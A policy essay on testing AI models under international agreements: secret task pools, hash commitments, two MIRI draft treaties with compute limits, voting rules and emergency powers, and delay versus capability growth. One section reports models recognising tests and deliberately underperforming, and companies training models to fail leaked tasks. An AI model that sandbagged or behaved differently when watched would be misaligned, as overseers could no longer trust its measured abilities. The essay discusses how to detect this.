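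The network does not seem to have run an exercise with all or most of its members in 2026. Korea and Singapore ran a smaller one together, after the third exercise showed that agents can mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) described it in January, and Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) followed with a report in June. One advantage of a non-binding network is that two institutes can arrange such a test without waiting for the other eight.

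### Approving questions without seeing them

The joint exercises used mostly public tasks, and the institutes put the translated prompts from the second exercise online. Public material is fine for comparing methods, but using it in a test with consequences would be a serious mistake. NAAIMES advises keeping questions or answers private where possible, so that models cannot be trained on them.

States, however, usually want to approve the rules that bind them. A state that approves every question has a copy of every question, and its officials could pass them to the country's AI companies. A company wanting to stay below the threshold could then train its model to fail those particular tasks while keeping the skill they measure. Accidental leaks can also push an ordinary model over the threshold.

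Canada's institute has argued for "selective disclosure", according to UK AISI. Testers would publish a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive material, such as questions about biological weapons or tricks for getting past safeguards. That is sensible for one institute, but a multinational body would also have to decide who may hold the withheld material. It could do so in at least three ways.

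**Approve a specification.** The members would vote on a description of the test and a few examples:

1. A working group describes the threat scenario, the mix of subjects, the difficulty, the number of attempts, the marking guide and the threshold.
2. The secretariat writes ten sample tasks to match.
3. The members approve the description and the samples, or send them back.
4. The secretariat writes the real tasks in secret and never uses the samples in a test.

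Members of the OPCW already accept something like this when their laboratories are tested on blind samples. But the specification has to set the difficulty of the tasks, or the staff could write tasks anywhere between Intercode and Cybench in difficulty. One way to do this is to run each new set of tasks on several older models and require scores close to those on the previous set. This works less well once new models are far ahead of the old ones, because tasks that are equally hard for a weak model may not be equally hard for a strong one. The members would also have to trust the staff, who each have a home country and may return there to a job in government or at an AI company.

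The secretariat can draw each test from a sealed pool of tasks. Suppose five states each write 200 tasks and give them to the secretariat without showing the others. When a company submits a model, the secretariat draws 100 of the 1,000 tasks at random. No state knows more than a fifth of the pool.

A state that writes a fifth of the tasks can still help its own company cheat. Suppose A's leading company has a model that would solve 71% of the tasks, and A gives the company the 200 tasks A wrote. If the company trains the model to fail all of them, its expected score drops to 80% of 71%, or about 57%, which is below the 65% threshold. The secretariat can prevent this by leaving out A's tasks when it tests a model from A and drawing 25 from each of the other four states.

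But then A's rivals write the whole test. Suppose a model can solve 62% of fair tasks. If B makes its tasks slightly easier, so that the model solves 19 of B's 25 instead of 15 or 16, the expected total rises to 65.5 and A's company has to add safeguards. The secretariat could compare results by author, but the model would score 19 or more by chance about one time in ten even if B had been honest. The secretariat would need several tests to gather enough evidence against B, and B could say that its tasks cover a different skill.

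Chance can distort the result even if every state is honest. With 100 tasks drawn from a fair pool of 800, the 62% model would reach 65% nearly 30% of the time. Drawing 400 tasks would cut that to about 5%, but would use up half the pool. Companies usually run their models on their own computers, so they can record each task as it arrives. The secretariat should therefore use each task only once, which limits the pool to eight tests of 100 tasks. It could reuse tasks if it ran the models on its own machines, but the companies would have to hand over the weights. The institutes have mostly avoided this problem in their joint exercises by choosing open models, which anyone can download.

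**Publish fingerprints in advance.** A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, a kind of digital fingerprint. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a different one. With a good function, nobody has a practical way to work back to the file or to make a second file that matches. States could use this to prove that nobody swapped the tasks:

1. Each author adds some random characters to a task, so that a developer who guesses the wording cannot confirm the guess, and computes the fingerprint.
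2. The secretariat publishes all the fingerprints before any company submits a model.
3. After the test, it shows the tasks it used to an agreed panel, or to everyone.
4. The panel computes the fingerprints again and checks that they match.

The fingerprint should also cover the marking guide, the settings and the software, since differences in answer limits and answer-extraction software together changed Llama's maths score by several points. States could use the same method to prevent rigging of the draw that selects the tasks. Each state publishes the fingerprint of a secret number, then they all reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which tasks to use. One honest state is enough to make the draw unpredictable. However, the last state to reveal its number will know the result before the others do, and may refuse to reveal the number if it dislikes the result, so the rules need a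 penalty for refusing.

A matching fingerprint shows that a task has not changed, but not that the task was any good or that its author kept it secret. The misnamed file in the cyber exercise would also have had to stay, because correcting its name would have changed the fingerprint. The members would need a rule for dropping faulty tasks after the test.

A cautious body could combine all three methods. Its members would approve a specification, several states would write tasks to match it, and fingerprints of the tasks would reveal any later changes. This would make most kinds of tampering harder, but it would be expensive. Somebody would have to write hundreds of new tasks every year, and smaller members may not have the experts. Kenya's ten fraud tasks are a useful but small precedent.

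### Models that notice the test

Even a secret test can give a misleading score if the model realises it is being tested. One agent in the third joint exercise had to invent an identity and use it to apply for a US Social Security number. It did so, but described the task as a simulation and reminded the user to act responsibly. The testers saw at least two such cases in English for one model and at least five for the other. They thought unrealistic tools caused much of this.

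When a model thinks a test scenario isn't real, it is hard to know which way to correct its score. The model may do something harmful that it would refuse to do for an actual customer, so the test would overstate the danger. It may also behave better because it thinks someone is watching, and then the test would understate the danger.

The guidance of July 2026 asks testers to report any case in which a model says it is being tested, and to discuss how this might affect the result. But NAAIMES warn that a model may recognise a test without saying so, and that measuring this is an open research problem. A treaty should therefore be careful about judging tests by how often models mention being tested. If it voided every test in which more than 5% of transcripts mentioned testing, a company could avoid the rule by training its model not to mention it.

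A related problem is that models may underperform on tests. Britain's AI Security Institute worried in its early essay that someone might manipulate a system to fail particular tests. A model might also hold back without anyone intending it. In 2026, developers and government testers reported that some leading models recognised tests, and that some models did worse work on certain tasks without disclosing it.

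Sometimes the lack of effort is obvious. In the cyber exercise, Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed baseline runs, often with an explanation. A model that writes plausible but faulty code is much harder to catch. Testers can look for odd patterns, such as solving hard tasks but failing easy ones of the same kind. They can also fine-tune the model on similar tasks. If its score jumps after very little training, it probably had the skill already. Neither check is conclusive, and fine-tuning requires access that companies may not want to give.

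Both problems are reasons to revise a test before it becomes too easy. If several new models in a row recognise the same simulated bank, the staff should rebuild it, whatever the scores were. Under the specification approach they could do this without a vote, because the scenario and the threshold would stay the same. But the members would probably want to approve a change from a simulated bank to records of real customers.

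### Who may throw out a result

A treaty with a threshold also needs a rule on who may declare a score invalid. Suppose a model scores 58% against the 65% threshold, and in 12 of the 100 transcripts it writes that the task looks like a test. Its company will say that the score counts, while a rival government will say that the model deliberately underperformed. If the score had been 71%, the government would probably have defended it and the company would probably have called it invalid, arguing that the model was only responding to what looked like a test.

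Neither the company nor any government should make this decision alone, though each should be able to ask for a review. The secretariat is the natural choice, but its staff ran the test and may not want to admit that it went wrong. The OPCW has a quality manager from a different unit certify its chemical database, and an AI body could do the same for its results. The reviewers could read a sample of transcripts before learning the total score, which would make it harder for them to choose a ruling for its effect on that score. They would also need a list of grounds agreed in advance, such as a faulty task, a leak, the wrong version of the model, or strong signs of underperformance.

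The rule also has to cover what happens to the model after a result is thrown out. If the company can release the model without extra safeguards, it gains from a model that spoils its own tests. If the safeguards apply until there is a valid score, the company has a reason to build a model that testers can measure, but a hostile reviewer could delay that score indefinitely. The second rule seems safer, as long as the secretariat must repeat the test with new tasks within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days. If the second result is also invalid, the test may well be at fault, and its drafters should have to revise it.

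## Two draft treaties that would let an agency change AI limits

The national institutes' network has no power to set a binding threshold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, has drafted two treaties under which an international agency could change binding limits on AI, sometimes overnight. MIRI believes that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, and it wants governments to stop anyone from building it until people know how to do so safely. The drafts specify in unusual detail who may change a limit, how fast, and over whose objection, so they are useful even to people who think the danger is much smaller.

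MIRI's technical governance team wrote *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The treaty would create an agency with a 15-member council that decides by majority. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) replaces that council with one made up of the United States and China, which would have to agree on every active decision.

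No government has adopted either draft treaty. The drafters present both as illustrations and call the numbers guesses, and in September they said they were not experts in international law. Some of the gaps below are probably oversights, but real negotiators would have to fill them.

### Why the limits count computing

Both MIRI drafts ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may go ahead under supervision, and smaller ones need no permission. The main decision therefore comes before a model is trained, whereas in the invented treaty from the earlier sections, testers measure a trained model and a score of 65 out of 100 triggers safeguards.

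MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the draft limits the computing used in training. The drafters would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, and afterwards it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. A company can estimate how much computing it will use before it starts, and inspectors can check that estimate against the chips.

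The drafters chose 10^24 FLOP by judgement. A training run of that size cost about a million dollars in 2025 and was a little smaller than the one behind DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model then close to the frontier. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 H100s, the Nvidia chip the drafters use as their reference, so hobbyists are unlikely to reach it by accident. MIRI admits that adopting these limits would mean gambling that nobody can build superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP.

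A commenter on MIRI's post thought that superintelligence might be possible with as little as 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on a single H100. Nobody could police computing at that scale, so the commenter wanted a plan that doesn't depend on doing so. The draft treaty tries to address this by also restricting research, so that methods this efficient are never found. The plan therefore depends heavily on the research ban, which is much harder to verify than a count of chips.

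If the ban is not fully effective, the agency will have to lower the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. The table shows what would happen if that rate continued.

| Years after the start | Training at the start that a run of 10^24 FLOP would now match | Limit that would hold ability steady |
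|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |

After a little over four years, a run just below 10^22, which needs no permission, would match a run at the level originally banned. The drafters compare their cap with the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But the size of a kiloton doesn't change, so that limit did not loosen while the two governments kept it at the same number.

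### What the tests are for

Article XIII of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft lets the agency test models that developers have trained within the rules, and use the results to judge whether the thresholds need revision. The November text has nearly the same clause. Suppose a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP solves 70 of 100 cyber tasks, when earlier models trained with the same amount of compute solved 40. The staff might take this as evidence that training methods have improved and propose a lower limit, but neither draft sets a score that would require them to do so.

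The November draft's rules for supervised training come closer to setting a capability threshold. If monitoring finds "worrisome" capabilities or behaviours, the staff can pause the run, or a whole class of runs, until they think it is safe to continue. The draft doesn't define "worrisome", so the staff would have to decide case by case what is too capable.

Article XIII also leaves a large gap because it covers only models that come out of declared training within the limits. Both drafts assume that much stronger models already exist, trained before the treaty with far more than 10^24 FLOP, and people could keep using them. The agency would have no clear right to test one unless somebody trained it further and declared the run. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better and that the agency has reason to keep track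 of this, but their treaty text doesn't give it the power to do so.

In August 2025 the drafters judged that running existing models did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. Models have improved a great deal since then. The drafters accept that once a model can do serious harm just by running, governments have to control its use as well as its training, and they warn that this would take more invasive measures. Untested old models will matter more the longer governments wait to sign.

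### Who holds each power

The two drafts give many of the same jobs to technical staff under a Director-General. They differ mainly in what governments can do about the results.

| Decision | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a new compute limit | Staff, through the Director-General | Staff, through the Director-General |
| Adopt it | Majority of council members voting | Staff, unless the US or China vetoes it |
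| Change it in an emergency | Director-General, for 30 days | Director-General, for 30 days |
| Keep the emergency change after that | Majority of council members voting | US and China together |
| Choose test methods | The agency | Staff, unless the US or China vetoes them |
| Order a challenge inspection | Majority of the council | US and China together |
| Appoint or dismiss the Director-General | Two-thirds of the council | US and China together |
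| Amend the main text | All parties | US and China together |

A government that wants a lower limit would normally have to persuade the Director-General to propose it. At the OPCW, only member states can propose a change to the chemical schedules. Having staff propose changes addresses part of the problem that stalled the nuclear annexes, where every government waited for another to go first. But the staff need only propose changes "as necessary", with no deadline. Both drafts schedule a review conference every three years. At the rate in the table above, a fixed limit would loosen by a factor of 27 in that time.

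The "Adopt it" row for November depends on whether one follows Article III or Article XIV. Under Article III, the technical body "proposes" changes, which suggests that both governments must approve them. Under Article XIV, it may make changes itself unless one of the governments vetoes them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the Article XIV arrangement, so that is probably what the drafters meant.

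The draft sets no deadline for the veto, however. Suppose the staff lower the ban threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 and neither government objects. If a new American administration wants larger models two years later, it could, on a literal reading, veto the old decision and restore 10^24 by itself. The drafters say their agreement resists pressure to relax the limits because relaxing them takes consensus, but that is true only if the right to veto a change expires. A deadline of 60 or 90 days would fix this.

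### Six votes out of fifteen

The September council has permanent seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected seats distributed by region. The agency's structure comes from the OPCW and its voting rules from the IAEA. Each member has one vote, with no extra weight for chips or money, and no member has a veto.

The council tries for consensus first. If it hasn't reached consensus after 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. A quorum is two-thirds of the council, or ten members. If only ten attend, six votes are enough when all of them vote, and fewer are enough when some abstain.

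| Members present | Abstentions | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 |

The United States and China could both vote no, along with two allies, and still lose by six to four. If all five permanent members stayed away in protest, the ten elected members would still have a quorum, so the five would need one more member to stay away to prevent a meeting.

Another line in the same article requires "a majority" for most decisions. If that means a majority of the whole council, a decision needs at least eight votes, however many members attend. The more specific rule for contested changes should probably prevail, but a government that had lost by six to four would argue that the change needed eight votes.

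A small majority could also loosen the rules. The six votes needed to lower the ban to 10^23 are also enough to raise it to 10^28, which would leave the treaty with very little to enforce. Fundamental revisions to an article's purpose require a full amendment, and raising the ban that far surely comes close to one, but the treaty doesn't specify who decides what counts as fundamental. Half of the elected seats also change hands every year, so a close decision might not last. Neither draft makes it harder to relax a limit than to tighten one. Negotiators who share MIRI's fears could let a simple majority tighten a limit and require three-quarters to relax it.

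### What happens on day 31

If waiting would pose a security risk, both drafts let the Director-General immediately change the compute limits, the size of chip cluster that owners must declare, and the boundaries of forbidden research. A change lasts thirty days and then needs the council's approval.

The drafters' figures support the case for such a power. The drafters estimate that 16 H100s need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A thousand would need about 12 days. If the agency's staff learned that a new method had made runs of that size dangerous, a company could finish one while diplomats were still arranging a meeting.

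In the September draft, the power mostly saves the time needed to assemble the council's ten members, because the council can vote after one day without consensus. The change stays if six of the ten vote for it.

In the November draft, either government can end an emergency change by doing nothing. Suppose that on 1 March the Director-General lowers the monitoring threshold from 10^22 to 10^21, after finding that small unmonitored runs now produce surprisingly capable models. China wants to keep the change, but the United States doesn't. If the United States does nothing, the change lapses on 31 March and runs between 10^21 and 10^22 are no longer monitored. An ordinary change stays in force until a government vetoes it, so the Director-General would do well to make an ordinary change alongside the emergency one, which would force the objecting government to veto it openly.

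Lowering the ban is different, because another rule in the November draft effectively lets the stricter government set the limit for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Each of these runs needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and either may refuse. If an emergency ban on runs above 10^23 lapsed on 31 March, China's inspectors could still refuse every American run above that level, one at a time.

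Requiring both signatures would work badly in practice, even though it looks safe. If three runs had just been refused in California, American inspectors would find faults in the next three in Shanghai. The two sides might block nearly everything, including useful medical models, or tacitly agree to approve whatever the other submits. A company in France would also need both signatures, though France has no seat on the council.

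Once an American run has started, the United States can apparently veto a pause by the staff and keep the run going, because the pause is a decision of the technical body. The draft doesn't specify whether a Chinese inspector may then withdraw an approval already given.

The thirty days themselves are also unclear in places:

- Neither draft forbids the Director-General from issuing the same emergency change again on day 31.
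- Neither restricts the power to tightening, although it is hard to imagine an emergency that calls for a looser limit.
- In the November draft, a government may or may not be able to veto an emergency change before the thirty days are up.

If a government can veto a change at once, the thirty-day guarantee has no force against either of the two states that matter most. If it can't, a Director-General could make the change permanent by repeatedly renewing it. Under September's version, two-thirds of the council could dismiss a Director-General who did this. November's version requires both governments to agree to the dismissal, so a government that liked the change could keep the Director-General in office until the four-year term ended. The two governments would then have to agree on a successor, and there is no rule for what happens if they can't.

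### Who chooses the tests, and who sees them

Testing methods get much less attention than the compute limits. Under Article XIII of the September draft, "the ISIA" (the International Superintelligence Agency) determines the methods and may update them. The draft doesn't specify which of the agency's three organs (the conference of all parties, the council or the staff) makes these decisions. The staff would probably choose, because agency officials run the tests and Article XIII isn't on the list of articles whose technical details go to the council for approval.

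This may well be the right answer, because it lets the staff replace an outdated test without waiting for a vote and keeps the questions away from governments with companies to protect. But nobody outside the staff would approve the number of attempts per task, or any other choice about elicitation. Governments might accept this because the results only inform a later decision, but they would still be voting on a compute limit partly because of a score based on choices they had never approved.

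They might not see much of the evidence, either. The agency "may" tell officials which tests it has run and "may" give them a summary. The Director-General can release details if that might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction, a condition that would be hard to meet in a routine argument about scoring. A council member who doubts a result has no stated right to read the transcripts.

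The November draft keeps this wording but adds a rule that contradicts it. Under Article X, the technical body has to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered, which seems to include test questions, transcripts and scores. Other parties would get a summary at best. The two governments whose companies lead the field would have every question before the next test and could leak the questions to those companies. The rule is meant to help each side check the other, which is sensible for chip registers and inspection reports, but the draft could have made an exception for unused test questions.

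Either government may also veto a test method. If the staff wanted to increase the number of attempts per task from one to three, the government whose model was closest to exceeding a limit could block the change.

### Rewriting the treaty itself

The September rules for a full amendment, in Article XIV of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, borrow from two parts of the chemical weapons treaty and mix them up. Any party may propose an amendment, and a third of the parties must support considering it. Paragraph 4 then requires all parties to accept it, with no negative votes. Under paragraph 5, an amendment recommended by the council counts as approved unless a party rejects it within 90 days.

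If 90 of 100 parties accept an amendment, none object and ten never reply, the amendment fails under paragraph 4, because ten have not accepted it, but passes under paragraph 5. The most likely reading is that paragraph 5 is a shortcut for amendments that the council supports, but the drafters didn't say so.

The chemical weapons treaty applies its silence rule, under which a change passes if no party objects, only to technical annexes, and an objection sends the question to the Conference. MIRI's version allows changes to the main text under this rule, and a single objection blocks them. Any of the 100 parties could therefore prevent a change to the voting rules, while six council members could change the compute ban's threshold by a factor of ten. A large state that disliked the majority rule after joining would have no realistic way to change it.

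The rules for annexes are also unclear. The conference of all parties revises annexes on the council's recommendation, but the draft does not specify the majority required. The compute limits are currently in the main text, though the commentary suggests that such details might belong outside it, as the details of nuclear safeguards do. Moving the limits to an annex could involve every party in a decision that the council was supposed to make alone.

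In the November draft, the United States and China can amend anything by agreeing with each other. They must send the other parties their proposal with an explanation, but the others have no vote. Other parties may suggest amendments, which the council can ignore. This makes amendments very fast, but the roughly 190 other countries, if they joined, would have to accept whatever the two governments decided later. Scher and colleagues expect most to join anyway, because of the two countries' influence, because only members may own large clusters of AI chips, and because holdouts could face sanctions.

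### Two governments with a veto each

The drafters chose a smaller council mainly because they think power over the agreement should reflect power over AI, and because an agreement is easier to update when fewer governments have to consent. They also moved much of the checking from the agency to the two states' own inspectors and intelligence services, citing the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, which left verification to the parties. Those treaties are a better guide to what two rivals might sign than an agency in which ten elected members can outvote them both.

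The argument about numbers is right, but limited. If each government independently has a 90% chance of accepting a given change, two governments will both accept it 81% of the time. With vetoes for all five permanent members of the Security Council, the figure would fall to 59%, and with 15 vetoes, to 21%. The drafters leave room for more council members, perhaps states with special leverage over chips, but each would add another veto.

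The independence assumption is optimistic, though, because a stricter limit usually hurts one of the two countries more. The two-state council works best for a danger that both governments see and neither can exploit.

The drafters more or less assume that situation. They write that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to stop, and that the United States would lose its lead under the agreement. They expect leaders who understood the risk to accept that loss, since even a 10% chance of extinction should be reason enough. If both governments come to share that view, almost any voting rule will work. The rule matters if one of them later stops worrying, perhaps because its scientists think they have solved the safety problem. The November council could not tighten any limits then.

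The council also can't judge its own members without their consent. A challenge inspection needs the agreement of both governments, so China could refuse one in China, which no state can do alone at the OPCW. The council also decides whether somebody has broken the agreement, and no clause makes the accused government step aside, so the United States could block a ruling against itself. Each side would still have its own intelligence, its inspectors at declared sites, and a right under Article XII to sabotage or even attack facilities that it credibly believes are being used to develop superintelligence. The council reviews such attacks afterwards, again by consensus, so a dispute between the two leading states would move from formal procedure to threats quite early.

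Events so far are only a weak test. MIRI sketches a path that begins with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then adds secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs. Binding limits come only after the two sides have tried out ways of checking each other. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in 2026, and the dialogue they scheduled for November, belong near the start of that path. The two governments can use an incident channel without agreeing on what is too dangerous, because each decides for itself when to call and neither gives the other a say over its companies.

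The channel could still make the thirty-day rule more workable. Thirty days is very little time for two governments to examine a secret test result, argue about it and get approval at home, but officials who had already handled a few smaller incidents together might manage it. However, a shared veto over training runs would bind both governments far more tightly than the September call or the Paris declaration, and neither government signed either one when it came out.

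### What a state can do after losing

A government that loses a vote can obey the decision, disobey it or leave the treaty. Both drafts allow a party to withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The government makes that judgement itself, so it could count a lost vote as such an event.

Leaving is meant to be painful. During the 12 months, the departing state must hand over or disable, under supervision, all its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Afterwards it can still face sanctions and, as a last resort, military action if it seems to be developing superintelligence. Neither draft lets a party reject one new limit and stay in, which the ship safety treaty allows shipping states to do. A government that objects only to a lower threshold must either accept it or give up its AI industry.

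This is a strong reason for a small country to stay, but it is hard to believe in the case of the United States or China, because the other members would have to shut down a nuclear power's data centres against its will, or bomb them. If six members were about to outvote both countries under the September design, both sides would know this. The two countries would have no formal veto, but a believable threat to leave could serve as one, and the six might settle for a weaker limit or none.

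The drafters' own notes include some discouraging precedents. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, despite the sanctions it could expect. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban intermediate-range missiles indefinitely. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the limits either. The treaty was between two countries, so neither had been outvoted. A veto lets a state block new rules it doesn't want, but the state may still abandon the agreement if it tires of the old rules or believes its rival is cheating.

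Under the November draft, a withdrawal would also stop the council from working as intended. If the United States gave notice, it would apparently keep its seat and its veto for 12 months, the same period in which the council is supposed to approve arrangements for taking American chips out of American control. Once the United States left, China would be the only member of the council, which decides by consensus, and could amend the agreement alone for every remaining party. Most of the other parties would presumably leave as well. An obvious fix would be a clause that suspends a departing member's vote and names a replacement, though the remaining states would disagree about which state to name.

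Scher and colleagues recognise that withdrawal is a weak point and list stronger deterrents that they left out of the text. The two countries could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. They could build new chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. Or they could put the most important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if a party left. Each of these would penalise withdrawal without resorting to war, but would also make losing a vote more serious, because the losing state could no longer leave and keep its computing power. A government that expected to lose often would be foolish to agree to them under the September draft's majority rule. It might agree under the November draft, which lets it refuse any new limit it dislikes, if it trusted the other side never to use the shutdown switch in an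 unrelated dispute.

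## One change to a test under each procedure

The invented treaty from the earlier sections requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 65 of 100 cyber tasks. Suppose it also requires testers to give the model one attempt per task and a budget of 2.5 million tokens. On 1 January 2027 the treaty's secretariat finds that models do much better when they have 50 million tokens and summarise their earlier work whenever they run out of room for it. Country A's leading model solves 58 tasks under the agreed rules and 74 with the new method.

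The secretariat proposes a package. Testers would use the new method and also switch to harder tasks, because next year's models will probably solve nearly all the old ones. A model that scored 65 on the old tasks would score only about 50 on the harder ones, so the threshold would drop to 50. The parts of the package depend on each other:

| Tasks | Method | A's score | Threshold | Extra safeguards? |
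|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 58 | 65 | No |
| Old | New | 74 | 65 | Yes |
| Harder | New | 60 | 65 | No |
| Harder | New | 60 | 50 | Yes |

The case resembles real events. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models larger token budgets, automatic summaries and repeated chances to submit an answer. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from large budgets, so a fixed budget can understate the abilities of each generation by more than the last. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on a set of hard mathematics problems, but a far larger increase added almost nothing on a set of medical questions.

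In the institutes' joint exercise of July 2025, doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly helped two open models. A government could have cited that result in good faith to set a budget of 2.5 million tokens in an annex, and the annex would probably have been out of date within a year.

### The same proposal under ten rules

The table applies the procedures from the earlier sections to such a change. For the ozone and ship safety treaties, the times include the six months' notice before a meeting.

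| Procedure | Who may propose | Who can block | Whom it binds | Shortest time | Observed time | Rule meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical schedules | A member state | More than a third of members voting at the Conference | All members | 4–5 months | 600 days | Old list, plus the general ban |
| Chemical reference data | Expert group, through the Director-General | 14 of 41 Council members | All members, but a host can refuse some data | No minimum | 89–292 days | Old database |
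| Nuclear reporting annexes | A member state or the secretariat | In practice, probably any state in the expert group | States with an Additional Protocol | 4 months after the Board approves | Never used | List from 1997 |
| Nuclear staff guidelines | Secretariat | A majority of the Board | The agency's own inspectors | At once | Best-known figures unchanged for over 40 years | Old figure |
| Ozone adjustments | A party | More than a third of parties voting, or half of either group | All parties | About 12 months | 14–16 months | Old limit |
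| Ship safety annex | A member state | More than a third of members, or those with half of tonnage | All members except objectors | 24 months | About 25 months | Old rule |
| EU compute threshold | Commission | Parliament, or 20 governments with 65% of the population | Companies that sell in the EU | 3 months after adoption, or less | Never used | Old threshold, but the Commission can designate models below it |
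| Institutes' network | Any member | Nobody | Nobody | No minimum | 20 months to the first guidance | Each institute's own test |
| MIRI's September draft | Staff | Half of the council members voting | All parties | At once, for 30 days | Not in force | Old limit, or an emergency change |
| MIRI's November draft | Staff | The United States or China | All parties | At once, for 30 days | Not in force | Old limit, or an emergency change |

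Under the chemical weapons procedure, the secretariat could not propose the change, so Country B, whose company trails A's, would presumably do so. If A objected and everyone kept to the novichok timetable, the new test would apply from 23 August 2028. On the timetable of the 2014 ship safety amendments, it would apply from about February 2029, and A could keep using the old test at home. If the European Commission had already drafted the change and adopted it on 1 January, the change would normally take effect in early April. The IAEA's staff could adopt the new method on the day they found it, or leave the old one in place for decades.

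The last column probably matters most to A. Under most of these procedures, the old rule stays in force while the change is disputed, so A gains from each day of delay even if it eventually loses the vote. The main exceptions are the general ban on chemical weapons, the Commission's power to designate a model, and the emergency powers in MIRI's drafts.

### What a delay costs

If ability doubles every *T* days and a change takes *L* days, then by the time the change takes effect, ability has grown by a factor of

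2^(*L*/*T*)

With *T* set at 90 days for illustration, 600 days allows about a hundredfold growth and 120 days about 2.5-fold.

In February 2026 AISI, the British institute, estimated that the best models' "time horizon" on cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months, or about 143 days, since late 2024. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, here 80%, measured by how long a human expert needs. Only three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or about 243 days.

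| Delay | Example | Growth if *T* = 90 | Growth if *T* = 143 | Growth if *T* = 243 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | One emergency period in MIRI's drafts | 1.3× | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| 120 days | Nuclear annexes, after the Board approves | 2.5× | 1.8× | 1.4× |
| 425 days | Ozone adjustment of 1995, with notice | 26× | 8× | 3× |
| 600 days | Nerve agent listing | 102× | 18× | 6× |
| 760 days | Ship safety amendments of 2014, with notice | 350× | 40× | 9× |

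This table counts days from a formal proposal. Counted from the Salisbury attack, the nerve agent listing took 826 days, long enough for 55-fold growth at one doubling every 143 days.

Scores stop at 100%, so an eighteenfold longer time horizon does not mean an eighteenfold higher score. METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, fits a curve on which each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success on a given task by a fixed amount. If a model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, halving the task length twice raises its odds from 1:1 to 4:1. Each halving of the task length therefore doubles the odds, and so does each doubling of the horizon.

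Suppose the best model solves 20% of a set of equally long tasks on the day of the proposal, which is odds of 1:4. At the institute's February rate, the best model at the time would solve about 31% after 120 days and about 82% after 600 days. A committee with a slow procedure should therefore pick tasks that look far too hard when it drafts the test.

### What the doubling time leaves out

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work alone or how much harm it could do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the group's tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are tidier than most real work. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and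 colleagues, 2026) had reported that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

Equal multiples are not equal steps in difficulty, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Errors in the estimates of how long humans take affect METR's doubling time less than they affect its horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in those human times and found that the doubling times moved by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The formula needs only the doubling time, but a treaty that set its threshold at, say, a four-hour horizon would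 depend on the less reliable horizon estimates.

Critics and enthusiasts disagree about whether the trend overstates or understates progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google report from their own work. The extrapolations were 33 and 41 times longer, and OpenAI's internal figure had also grown more slowly than the extrapolation predicted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment that progress at Anthropic has been about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If cyber progress also doubled in speed, the 18-fold growth over 600 days would become more than 300-fold.

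Naam's point matters less for an attacker's tools than for office work, because an attacker can pick the targets that suit the model. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) draws a similar distinction between average performance and the best an agent can do with enough resources, including a person to get it past incidental obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. The institute's estimate also came from tests capped at 2.5 million tokens. If McFadyen and colleagues are right that such caps increasingly understate what newer models can do, the true doubling time is shorter than 4.7 months. The institute also found that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had clearly beaten its trend. So 90 days may be close to correct for cyber tests.

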